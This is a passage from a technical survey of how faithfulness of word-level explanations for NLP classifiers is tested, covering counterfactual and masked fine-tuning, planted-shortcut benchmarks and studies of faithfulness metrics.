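In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed training models to expect missing words. Their reason was that a model's output on unfamiliar texts depends partly on arbitrary details of training. These include the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it sees any data. Readers expect a highlight to show which words the model learned from its training data to treat as evidence. Hase and colleagues called deletion scores "socially misaligned," Jacovi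 and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

### An untrained number in every score

The paper's example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, a program replaces it with the mask token, so the input is only a mask. BERT saw masks in pre-training, but the classifier was never trained to assign them a sentiment. Every word's score still depends on the classifier's output for the mask.

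Suppose two copies of the classifier differ only in their random seed. Both label "superb" and "awful" correctly with a confidence of 0.95. For the mask, copy A happens to give "positive" a probability of 0.10, while copy B gives it 0.80.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "superb" | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |
| Score of "awful" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |

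The copies agree about both words, but their explanations suggest that A responds mostly to praise and B mostly to blame.

The two copies are different models, and a faithful explanation of what each does with a mask should reflect that. But users don't send masks to a sentiment classifier, so this is a weak objection to the example. A better objection is that the example is extreme, since most words in a longer text remain after a deletion and the data may still largely determine the output. The paper does not measure how much the seed affects explanations of longer texts, and recommends that later work study this.

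### Five ways to remove a word

A replacement function is the rule for what takes a removed word's place. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- Attention mask: the word stays in its position, but the network gives it no attention, so nothing passes from it to the other words.
- Mask token: the token that BERT learned to fill in during pre-training takes the word's place.
- Slicing out: the program deletes the word and closes the gap.
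- Zero vector: a row of zeros replaces the word's embedding.
- Marginalising: the program averages over likely substitutes, as in input marginalisation.

The team trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, then measured accuracy after removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens with every removal function, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the input was less familiar to the model.

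The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Marginalising, which should produce the most natural texts, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best function.

That last result is weaker evidence against marginalising than it looks, because accuracy here depends on more than how familiar the text is to the classifier. According to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability”*, the team removed words from each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction, but marginalising required so much computation that they did this only once per text. Ten fragments together contain more of the text than one does. The substitutes can also point to the wrong label. If BERT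 fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great", the text is familiar, but the classifier may well mislabel the original review.

### Counterfactual training

The proposed remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The team chose the tokens at random because computing real explanations during training, at hundreds or thousands of runs each, would have taken too much compute.

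The training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets. It raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points for BERT on SNLI, the only combination on which the team tested this. The differences between the replacement functions also almost disappeared, though the team did not try marginalising, which was too slow to use in training. Mask tokens and zero vectors evidently differ mainly because an ordinary model has learned to handle one better than the other, and a model can learn to handle either.

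### Random search against LIME

Hase and colleagues then asked which methods find the explanations with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. A program can optimize either score directly by trying out sets of words. Random search draws sets of the permitted size, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the network. LIME uses almost all of them to fit its linear formula.

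Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons (five datasets, each with ordinary and counterfactually trained models). The margin was 21.5 points for ordinary models on SNLI but less than 0.1 for counterfactually trained models on MultiRC. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, winning 7 of the 10 comparisons.

Some arithmetic helps explain the SNLI result. Inputs average about 25 tokens, and at the strictest setting an explanation may keep two of them. An input of average length has only 300 such pairs, so 1,000 random draws will cover most of them. Random search also picks its words using the score later used to evaluate it, and LIME does not, so the comparison has the circularity that Pham and colleagues found in deletion tests. The comparison does show that LIME's top words can be far from the most sufficient set, which matters to anyone who presents them as enough to produce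 the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the words random search found.

The best method overall was a parallel local search. It starts from ten random sets, repeatedly swaps a kept word for a hidden one, and accepts a swap only if the score improves. On very short SST-2 sentences, where a program could check every possible set, this search found the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness.

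### Lower scores that may be more honest

The random search results below are in percentage points of confidence, with each ordinary model's score followed by that of the counterfactually trained model. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and FEVER consists of claims to check against a text.

| Dataset | Accuracy on complete texts (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
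|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by 24 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues argue that the old scores were inflated, although a drop is usually read as a sign of worse explanations. In their view, a model that was never trained on texts with missing words behaves erratically on them, so a search can easily find a combination of words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

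Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with a confidence of 0.90. Removing the sentence that contains the answer lowers this to 0.60, but removing some scattered irrelevant words happens to lower it to 0.10. A search for the highest comprehensiveness will therefore select the scattered words, with a score of 0.80. Once the model has been trained to handle missing words, removing those same words lowers its confidence only to 0.88. The search now selects the sentence, which is a more informative explanation despite its lower score of 0.30.

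This account is plausible, but the table also fits another. A model trained to answer from a twentieth of a text may have learned to rely on more words, in which case comprehensiveness would fall because the model depends less on any one set of them. Under either account, a higher score for one model than for another is no evidence that the first model's explanations are better. The team warns against preferring ordinary models because they seem "more easily explained".

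### Keeping the label or raising the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues' entropy fine-tuning also used fragments, but pushed the model to be unsure about them. Counterfactual training instead keeps the original label $y$, and so maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \bigl[\log f(y \mid x) + \log f(y \mid x_S)\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ is the text with only a random set of words $S$ left.

Keeping the label teaches a model as much confidence as the remaining words justify, provided that it doesn't memorise its training fragments. The same fragment comes from many examples, and the objective is highest when the model's confidence in each label matches how often that label goes with the fragment. This training therefore need not worsen the problem of 2018, even though individual examples can reward the model for answering confidently from "did". The entropy target, by contrast, teaches doubt even where a fragment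 contains good evidence.

For explanations, keeping the label seems the better choice, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness are only meaningful if the model's confidence tracks the remaining evidence. However, it does nothing to discourage reliance on annotation artefacts, since it trains the model to predict "contradiction" from "sleeping" alone.

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) independently used much the same training for models that predict the next word. They built an artificial language in which the correct confidence for an incomplete text is known. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then the majority digit. A model that can see only three of the digits, all of them 1s, should give the answer "1" a probability of about 0.79. They trained one model on complete strings and another on strings with random parts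 missing. The two predicted equally well from complete strings, but only the second was suitably unsure about incomplete ones. Good performance on complete texts therefore does little to determine how a model handles partial ones, as the argument about random seeds assumes.

They found a similar fault in GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. When its only input was the word "the", placed anywhere but at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Briefly fine-tuning it on text with missing words greatly reduced the problem.

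If a model is trained perfectly on the label-keeping target, its output for a text with a missing word is the same weighted average that input marginalisation computes with BERT's help. Leave-one-out on such a model would therefore have the weakness that Pham and colleagues found, and give predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons" almost no credit. Real models only approximate this behaviour, but training on gaps brings them closer to it.

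### Masked fine-tuning

Counterfactual training keeps at most half of the words in its shortened copies, whereas a full deletion test masks every share from 0% to 100%. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, covers the whole range. The recipe for fine-tuning RoBERTa is:

1. Leave half of the examples in each training batch as they are.
2. For each of the others, pick a rate at random between 0% and 100%, and mask roughly that share of the tokens. Keep the correct label.
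3. After training, select the version of the model that does best on a validation set containing a masked and an unmasked copy of every text.

On average across 16 datasets, the models performed no worse on complete texts, but they needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge on the artificial stories of bAbI-2 and bAbI-3.

When every word is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models fine-tuned in the usual way did worse than this baseline, while models trained to handle missing words matched it.

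There is no such baseline for partly masked texts, so the team used a statistical test called MaSF. It first records the network's internal activity on validation texts with random masks. It then checks how unusual the activity is when an explanation method selects the words to mask, and combines the results into a p-value. A value below 0.05 marks the masked texts as out-of-distribution. This check is needed because explanation methods don't choose words at random, so the texts they mask might still be out-of-distribution for a model trained on random masks.

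Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed the test consistently. The paper acknowledges that passing can't prove a text is familiar, only that the test found nothing odd. The test also examines the network's activity without checking whether the network's confidence is appropriate for the remaining words.

The team then scored explanations as in Recursive ROAR, but with no retraining. On that scale, 0 is no better than random and 100 is as damaging as masking everything at once. They tested nine measures, most of them in versions that either keep the sign of each score or rank words by its size alone. The table shows eight of them:

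| Measure | SST-2 | SNLI | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40.4 | 62.2 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, size only | 23.5 | 44.8 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 45.3 | 62.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, size only | 54.9 | 73.6 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | 9.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 113.5 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 186.6 | 136.0 |
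| Beam search | 187.3 | 205.2 | 139.2 |

Scores above 100 are possible because a signed measure masks the words that support the prediction and leaves the words that oppose it. This can push the model towards the wrong label, which hurts performance more than masking everything does. Comparisons should therefore not mix signed and unsigned measures.

On that basis, leave-one-out clearly beat the gradient methods on SST-2 and SNLI and roughly tied with integrated gradients on bAbI-2. Beam search, which looks for the most damaging order for masking the words, usually did best. The paper concludes that measures based on masking are consistently the most faithful, and that masked fine-tuning makes them more so.

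The second conclusion rests on argument alone, because the team ran no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They reasoned that the test would be invalid for a model not fine-tuned on masked inputs. The first conclusion also needs a caveat. Even with familiar masks, the test still favours measures that mask words, and beam search optimises the score used to judge it. The results do show that, for these models, leave-one-out is a good guide to which masks will do damage.

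### Explaining a model already in use

All these methods explain only models trained for the purpose, which *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* calls a significant limitation. A bank that already uses an ordinary loan classifier could fine-tune a copy on masked texts and explain the copy, but the copy may rely on different words than the original. The fine-tuning could teach the copy to use better evidence, and its heatmaps would then hide the original's defects.

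If the bank uses the new model instead, the explanations describe the model in use, and accuracy falls by an average of 0.7 points, a modest loss. But the bank has to decide this in advance, and it needs access to the model's weights. Someone investigating another company's model can't choose which model the company uses and doesn't have access to its weights.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and use it only to evaluate explanations of the original. This takes much less compute than ROAR because every explanation method can use the same copy, and random masks can't leak the label as ROAR's can. They also limit how much the test may remove, so that its inputs resemble those the copy was trained on. For example, if training masked at most 10% of a 100-word text and an explanation highlights 40 words, the test removes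 a random 10 of the 40 and averages the results over many draws.

The F-Fidelity paper tested its method by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, so that the correct ranking from best to worst was known. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text, which is good evidence that it can detect noise. But an explanation that describes the copy perfectly and the original badly would also get worse as noise is added, so the test doesn't show that the copy represents the original well. Hase and colleagues had raised this objection to an earlier proposal for a separate evaluation model.

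### Familiarity as part of the definition, 2026

Fine-tuning introduces masks after most of a network's training is done. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use them from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model that learns by restoring randomly masked words, with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the words masked. Most large language models are autoregressive, so they learn to predict each token from the ones before it and usually have no trained symbol for a missing word.

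The paper also redefines faithfulness, relative to a list of permitted changes to the model's input or internal state (its interventions) and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution has to meet both of these conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ the change that the scores imply, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \leq \xi$.
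- Validity: the model's training included changes of this kind.

Agreement is close to infidelity, but it limits the error for each change instead of averaging the squared errors. For "superb, brilliant", the leave-one-out scores agree exactly with single-word deletions. If the list also contains the deletion of both words, the scores predict that confidence will fall by 0.02, but it falls by 0.46, so the explanation is faithful only if the tolerance is at least 0.44. This definition improves on the looser one from 2020 because anyone who calls an explanation faithful under it has to specify which changes it covers and how large an error is acceptable.

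Validity is the more debatable condition. It makes a leave-one-out heatmap of an ordinary classifier unfaithful by definition, even if the heatmap predicts the effect of every deletion perfectly. The condition combines the question of whether the scores describe the model's behaviour accurately with that of whether the behaviour is worth knowing about. Hase and colleagues had kept these questions separate in their reply to Hooker and colleagues.

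Steerling-8B, which was trained with masks, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through thousands of labelled concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with masks.

The paper defines a word's score as the fall in the output when a mask replaces the word, a method known as leave-one-out. In practice, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, starting from the mask's embedding instead of zeros. In training, the model receives the embeddings at both ends of the path from the mask to the word, but not an embedding halfway between a mask and "superb". The validity condition is therefore not clearly met, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states on which the model was trained. The paper's four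 main measures of interpretability all concern the concepts, so they don't show whether the word scores meet the agreement condition.

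## Tests with planted answers, 2018–2022

Retraining and masked fine-tuning bring damaged texts closer to a model's training data. But they don't show which words the model used in the intact text, so they provide no correct answer to check an explanation against. Other researchers supplied one by building texts or training data in which a model has to use evidence in a known place. They then checked whether explanations identified that evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues had done something similar with small classifiers limited to ten words, and planted evidence extends the idea to networks too large to inspect.

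### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built hybrid documents from newsgroup posts on 20 topics and from Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. They split each test set into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A network classified each hybrid document. If it chose "Middle East politics", the evidence should lie in a sentence from a post on that topic. An explanation method therefore scored a hit if its top word came from a sentence whose source document had the predicted label.

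The table shows the share of hits for two of the five networks. "LIME variant" is the team's own method, which runs the network on 3,000 random stretches of one to six words and fits a linear formula to the results.

| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
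| Leave-one-out | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| LIME variant | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Random choice does well here because Yelp has only two labels, so most sentences in a hybrid usually have the predicted label. Even so, leave-one-out did worse than random choice for the convolutional network. Redundancy probably hurt leave-one-out, since deleting seven words at a time did better in every column.

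The planted answer in this test is only probably correct. A favourable review can contain a complaint, and a network may rely on a positive sentence from a negative review. An explanation that correctly identified that sentence would be scored as a miss. Poerner and colleagues acknowledged the problem and advised against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but argued that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is true only if the errors affect all methods about equally.

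In their other test, which had a clearer answer, a network read the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest was the subject, here "link". The LIME variant, which had done best on most of the hybrid documents, scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on four networks, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. Replacing one word at a time with zeros scored between 0.85 and 0.91. The LIME variant never shows the network more than six words at a time, so it can't detect connections across longer distances. A method's success on one kind of evidence is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

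### Three planted rules

Bastings and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film review sentence containing the name "eastwood". For the same BERT classifier, the gradient's L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with a label could find evidence for this in one heatmap and against it in another. Nobody could tell which heatmap was right because nobody knew how the classifier used the name.

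To get cases with a known answer, Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data and made them determine the label. They used three kinds of rule, shown here with made-up words:

| Rule | How it sets the label | Example labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "zorp" means negative and "quib" means positive | A zorp charming film |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "fen" is also present | A zorp charming fen film |
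| Ordered pair | Both words are present, and the first one decides | A zorp charming quib film |

The protocol has these steps:

1. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and replace each label with the one the rule prescribes. Add the copies to the dataset, making it 20% larger.
2. For the two-token rules, also put one token by itself into some ordinary examples and leave their labels alone. A single token is then familiar to the model but uninformative.
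3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on a set in which every example contains the shortcut.
5. If the checks succeed, explain the first model's predictions and see whether the planted tokens have the highest scores.

The checks in step 4 make the planted answer trustworthy. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of the planted examples right, compared with 50% for models trained without it. The rule sets the label regardless of what the review says, so a model can only get close to 100% by using the planted tokens. On ordinary examples, the models with the shortcut were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than the others, so they had still learned the real task.

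The team used two measures. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$\text{precision at } k = \text{average of } \frac{\text{planted tokens among the top } k}{k}.$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks "zorp" first and "quib" ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 when a single token is planted, or 2 when a pair is planted.

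### LIME against gradients

The tests covered SST-2, the much longer IMDB reviews, and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Each cell below gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced removed words with the unknown-word token. Integrated gradients started from the mask token for BERT and from zeros for the LSTM.

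| Network and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
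| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |

The gradient's L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT but missed about half of the two-token shortcuts for the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues had also found it weak on recurrent networks. Gradient × input showed almost the opposite pattern. LIME's performance varied least between the two networks, but it was clearly worse on pairs than on single tokens.

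Random deletion may explain that drop. If LIME deletes about half the words, a single token survives in about half of the samples, but both tokens of a pair survive together in only a quarter to a third. In the other samples the rule doesn't apply and the classifier uses the ordinary words instead, so LIME gives those words some of the credit.

This doesn't explain why LIME often ranked one token of a pair highly and the other far lower. For BERT on the Toxicity token in context, LIME's precision was 0.59, but its mean rank was 77. A developer reading down that heatmap would probably find one token and miss the other. Perhaps BERT relied on the two tokens unequally, in which case LIME may have been right to separate them. The accuracy checks can't settle this, because they show that a model follows the rule but not how much it relies on each token.

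LIME's precision also depended on its settings. Averaged over the nine BERT cases, it was 0.68 with 100 samples, 0.82 with 1,000 and 0.83 with 3,000. With 3,000 samples, replacing words with the mask token instead of the unknown-word token lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.78, and deleting them lowered it to 0.76. The team attributes this to BERT's fine-tuning, which included unknown-word tokens but no masks. That fits the argument that models handle removal better if they have trained on it. For the LSTM, however, precision averaged 0.85 with both the unknown-word token and deletion.

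The choice of summary mattered far more for BERT's gradients. Averaging the slopes for a word instead of taking their L2 norm reduced precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* reported success rates of only 12% to 13% for single planted tokens on SST-2.

### How far a good score carries

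Failing this test is strong evidence against a method in the setting tested. BERT's label for an SST-2 sentence with a single planted token depended on that token, but gradient × input ranked it first only 29% of the time. That makes gradient × input a poor choice for finding a similar shortcut in a similar classifier.

Success on these tests is harder to interpret because a planted token occurs nowhere else in the language and settles the label by itself or with one partner, whereas the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words. BERT also learned these tokens only through the planted rule, so they may stand out more sharply in its gradients than an ordinary word would. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's label. Their results support that advice, though each comes from a single training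 run. They don't support a general ranking of methods, and the team didn't test leave-one-out or SHAP.

Another gap in the test is that a program that always highlighted the rarest token in a text would pass easily without consulting the model. The protocol lacks the control needed to catch this, which is a set of texts that contain the same tokens but in which the model ignores them, so that every highlight on them counts as a false alarm. Still, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the test provides a known answer, which human highlights can't.

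### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) included useless lookalikes of the planted cue in some tests. They also changed the labels of the entire dataset. If a program keeps each example's binary label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, a model that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, this limit is 50%, so any accurate model must be using the cue.

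For text, the team gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received on average 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, so a heatmap would barely have highlighted them.

The team then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and chose those in the other half at random. When the second half was informative, the informative and random articles both got 12% to 13% of the attention. When the first half was informative, one network put nearly all its attention on the informative articles, but retrained copies did not. A reader who trusted the heatmap would have missed the only words that mattered, although low attention on "the" doesn't prove that the LSTM ignored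 it.

Select-then-predict models did better. When all the articles were informative, the models' selections were nearly perfect. When half of the review contained useless articles, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included some useless ones and missed some informative ones, especially in the 2016 design by Lei and colleagues. One informative article is enough for the correct label, so training offered little reward for finding the others. The predictor received every selected word, but a reader would be wrong to infer from the selection that it used them all.

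Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on photographs of birds. No method was reliable across different kinds of cue, and methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Absence is also a problem for text, because if a classifier calls a review negative for lacking the word "the", a method that deletes words has nothing to delete. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain a real model, by training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the method highlights it.

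### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the experimenter knows what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a cue (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) and others not to. They counted a network as reliant if adding the cue moved more than 85% of the pictures from other classes into the class associated with that cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

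On X-rays of hands, the team compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks given tagged X-rays. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network depends on it. Tests that use only reliant networks can't detect these false alarms.

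The team also compared the two kinds of network on X-rays without a tag, since a developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at those. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem, but their numbers are less clear. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps did differ between the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But two normal networks might differ just as much, and a developer with one network has nothing to compare it with.

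In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half were warned about possible shortcuts. With heatmaps, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 3, with or without a warning. Only warned participants who instead saw explanations based on named concepts gave it a 2. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a failure of heatmaps. However, among unwarned participants, those who saw heatmaps gave the normal classifier a 4 and the shortcut classifier a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Heatmaps may have made people slightly suspicious without being clear enough to make them reject the classifier.

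Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps do contain information about unknown shortcuts, often in a form people can't see. They trained a program to tell from a heatmap whether the network relied on a shortcut. On new networks it was right between 72% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its training used heatmaps from 140 networks already known either to rely on a shortcut or to be normal, and a developer with one suspect model doesn't have such a collection.

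Neither study used text. A shortcut made of words is visible, unlike a faint blur, but people may not recognize it as a shortcut. Few would be suspicious if an explanation highlighted an actor's name in a film review.

### Weaker cues and generative models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted that cue. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify extracts from film reviews, with one actor's name appearing only in positive training examples and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in only 0.3% of the training data, but inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. In another experiment, a name that matched its usual label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

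To test explanations, the team put either the planted name or a random one into the same reviews and measured how well the explanation scores separated the two. A method that highlights every name would do poorly on this test. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did. A new method based on the model's attention heads was about as good as LIME on one measure and better on another, and it needed one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. The planted names resemble natural cues more than invented tokens do, but GPT-2 was still choosing between two labels.

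Researchers have adapted the idea to models that write answers. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted malicious passages in long documents and checked whether attribution methods could find the ones behind a model's output. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) puts information that points to an answer into the prompt, then asks the model what it relied on. Leaving out information that influenced the answer counts as an omission, and naming information that had no influence counts as a false attribution.

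Neither of these tests trains a model on a planted rule and then scores individual words in its prompts, so both need separate evidence that the planted text affected the answer. Bastings and colleagues got that evidence from their accuracy checks. When a model generates text instead of a single label, each new word depends on the prompt and on the words the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for the earlier output as if they explained the influence of the prompt. Designers of a planted test for such a model have to specify whether it is meant to explain the influence of the prompt or of the earlier output.

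## Whether faithfulness scores can be trusted, from 2022

Planted cues provide a known answer, but only for models trained on them. For other models, researchers rely on scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can contradict each other. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of one network's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last, while a score that counts how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last.

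### Telling explanations from random scores

Chan and colleagues proposed testing a score by how often it puts the better of two explanations first. They call this its diagnosticity. For a score $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction,

$$D(F) = P(F \text{ ranks } u \text{ above } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v).$$

Diagnosticity is hard to measure because it requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. For $v$, the team gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. For $u$, they used LIME, leave-one-out or one of four gradient-based versions, and assumed this would nearly always be more faithful than random numbers. If the chance that this assumption is wrong for a pair is below $\varepsilon$, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

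They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two networks. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, convolutional network (%) | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69 | 75.53 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.60 | 75.14 | 5.0 |
| Correlation of word scores with confidence as words are added | 73.34 | 74.87 | 87.1 |
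| Correlation of word scores with the effects of deletion | 66.91 | 70.97 | 87.1 |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction changes | 67.62 | 64.04 | 39.4 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the prediction | 8.07 | 10.47 | 1.0 |

The last score can only be 0 or 1, so most pairs of explanations tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Its success rate is only 8% because it rarely separates two explanations, not because it usually ranks the random one higher.

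Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main argument for these two scores is that they need less computation. The third score in the table is nearly as diagnostic, but it needs one run of the model per word (193 for an average IMDB review).

Separating explanations from random numbers is a weak test, because a score could do so reliably and still rank LIME and gradients in the wrong order. The assumption about $u$ is also doubtful for some methods. In the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, one version of gradient × input did slightly worse than random scores for BERT on e-SNLI. If $\varepsilon$ were as high as 0.1, the possible error would be larger than the gaps between the top three scores. About a third of the supposedly faithful explanations also came from LIME and leave-one-out, which work by deleting words, as the winning scores do.

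### Changing words without removing them

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed two tests that don't delete any words.

The first test, sensitivity, alters the embeddings of the top-ranked words in the most harmful direction and looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of the text, $r$ the top-ranked words and $\delta$ a change that is zero for all other words. The score is

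$$\epsilon_r = \min \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x)+\delta) \neq y.$$

A lower value is better, because a small change to the words that matter should be enough. The second test, stability, swaps words for synonyms that barely change the model's confidence. It searches for the swaps that reorder the explanation most, then measures the rank correlation between the old order and the new one. (Yeh and colleagues had used "sensitivity" for something closer to this second test.)

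These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
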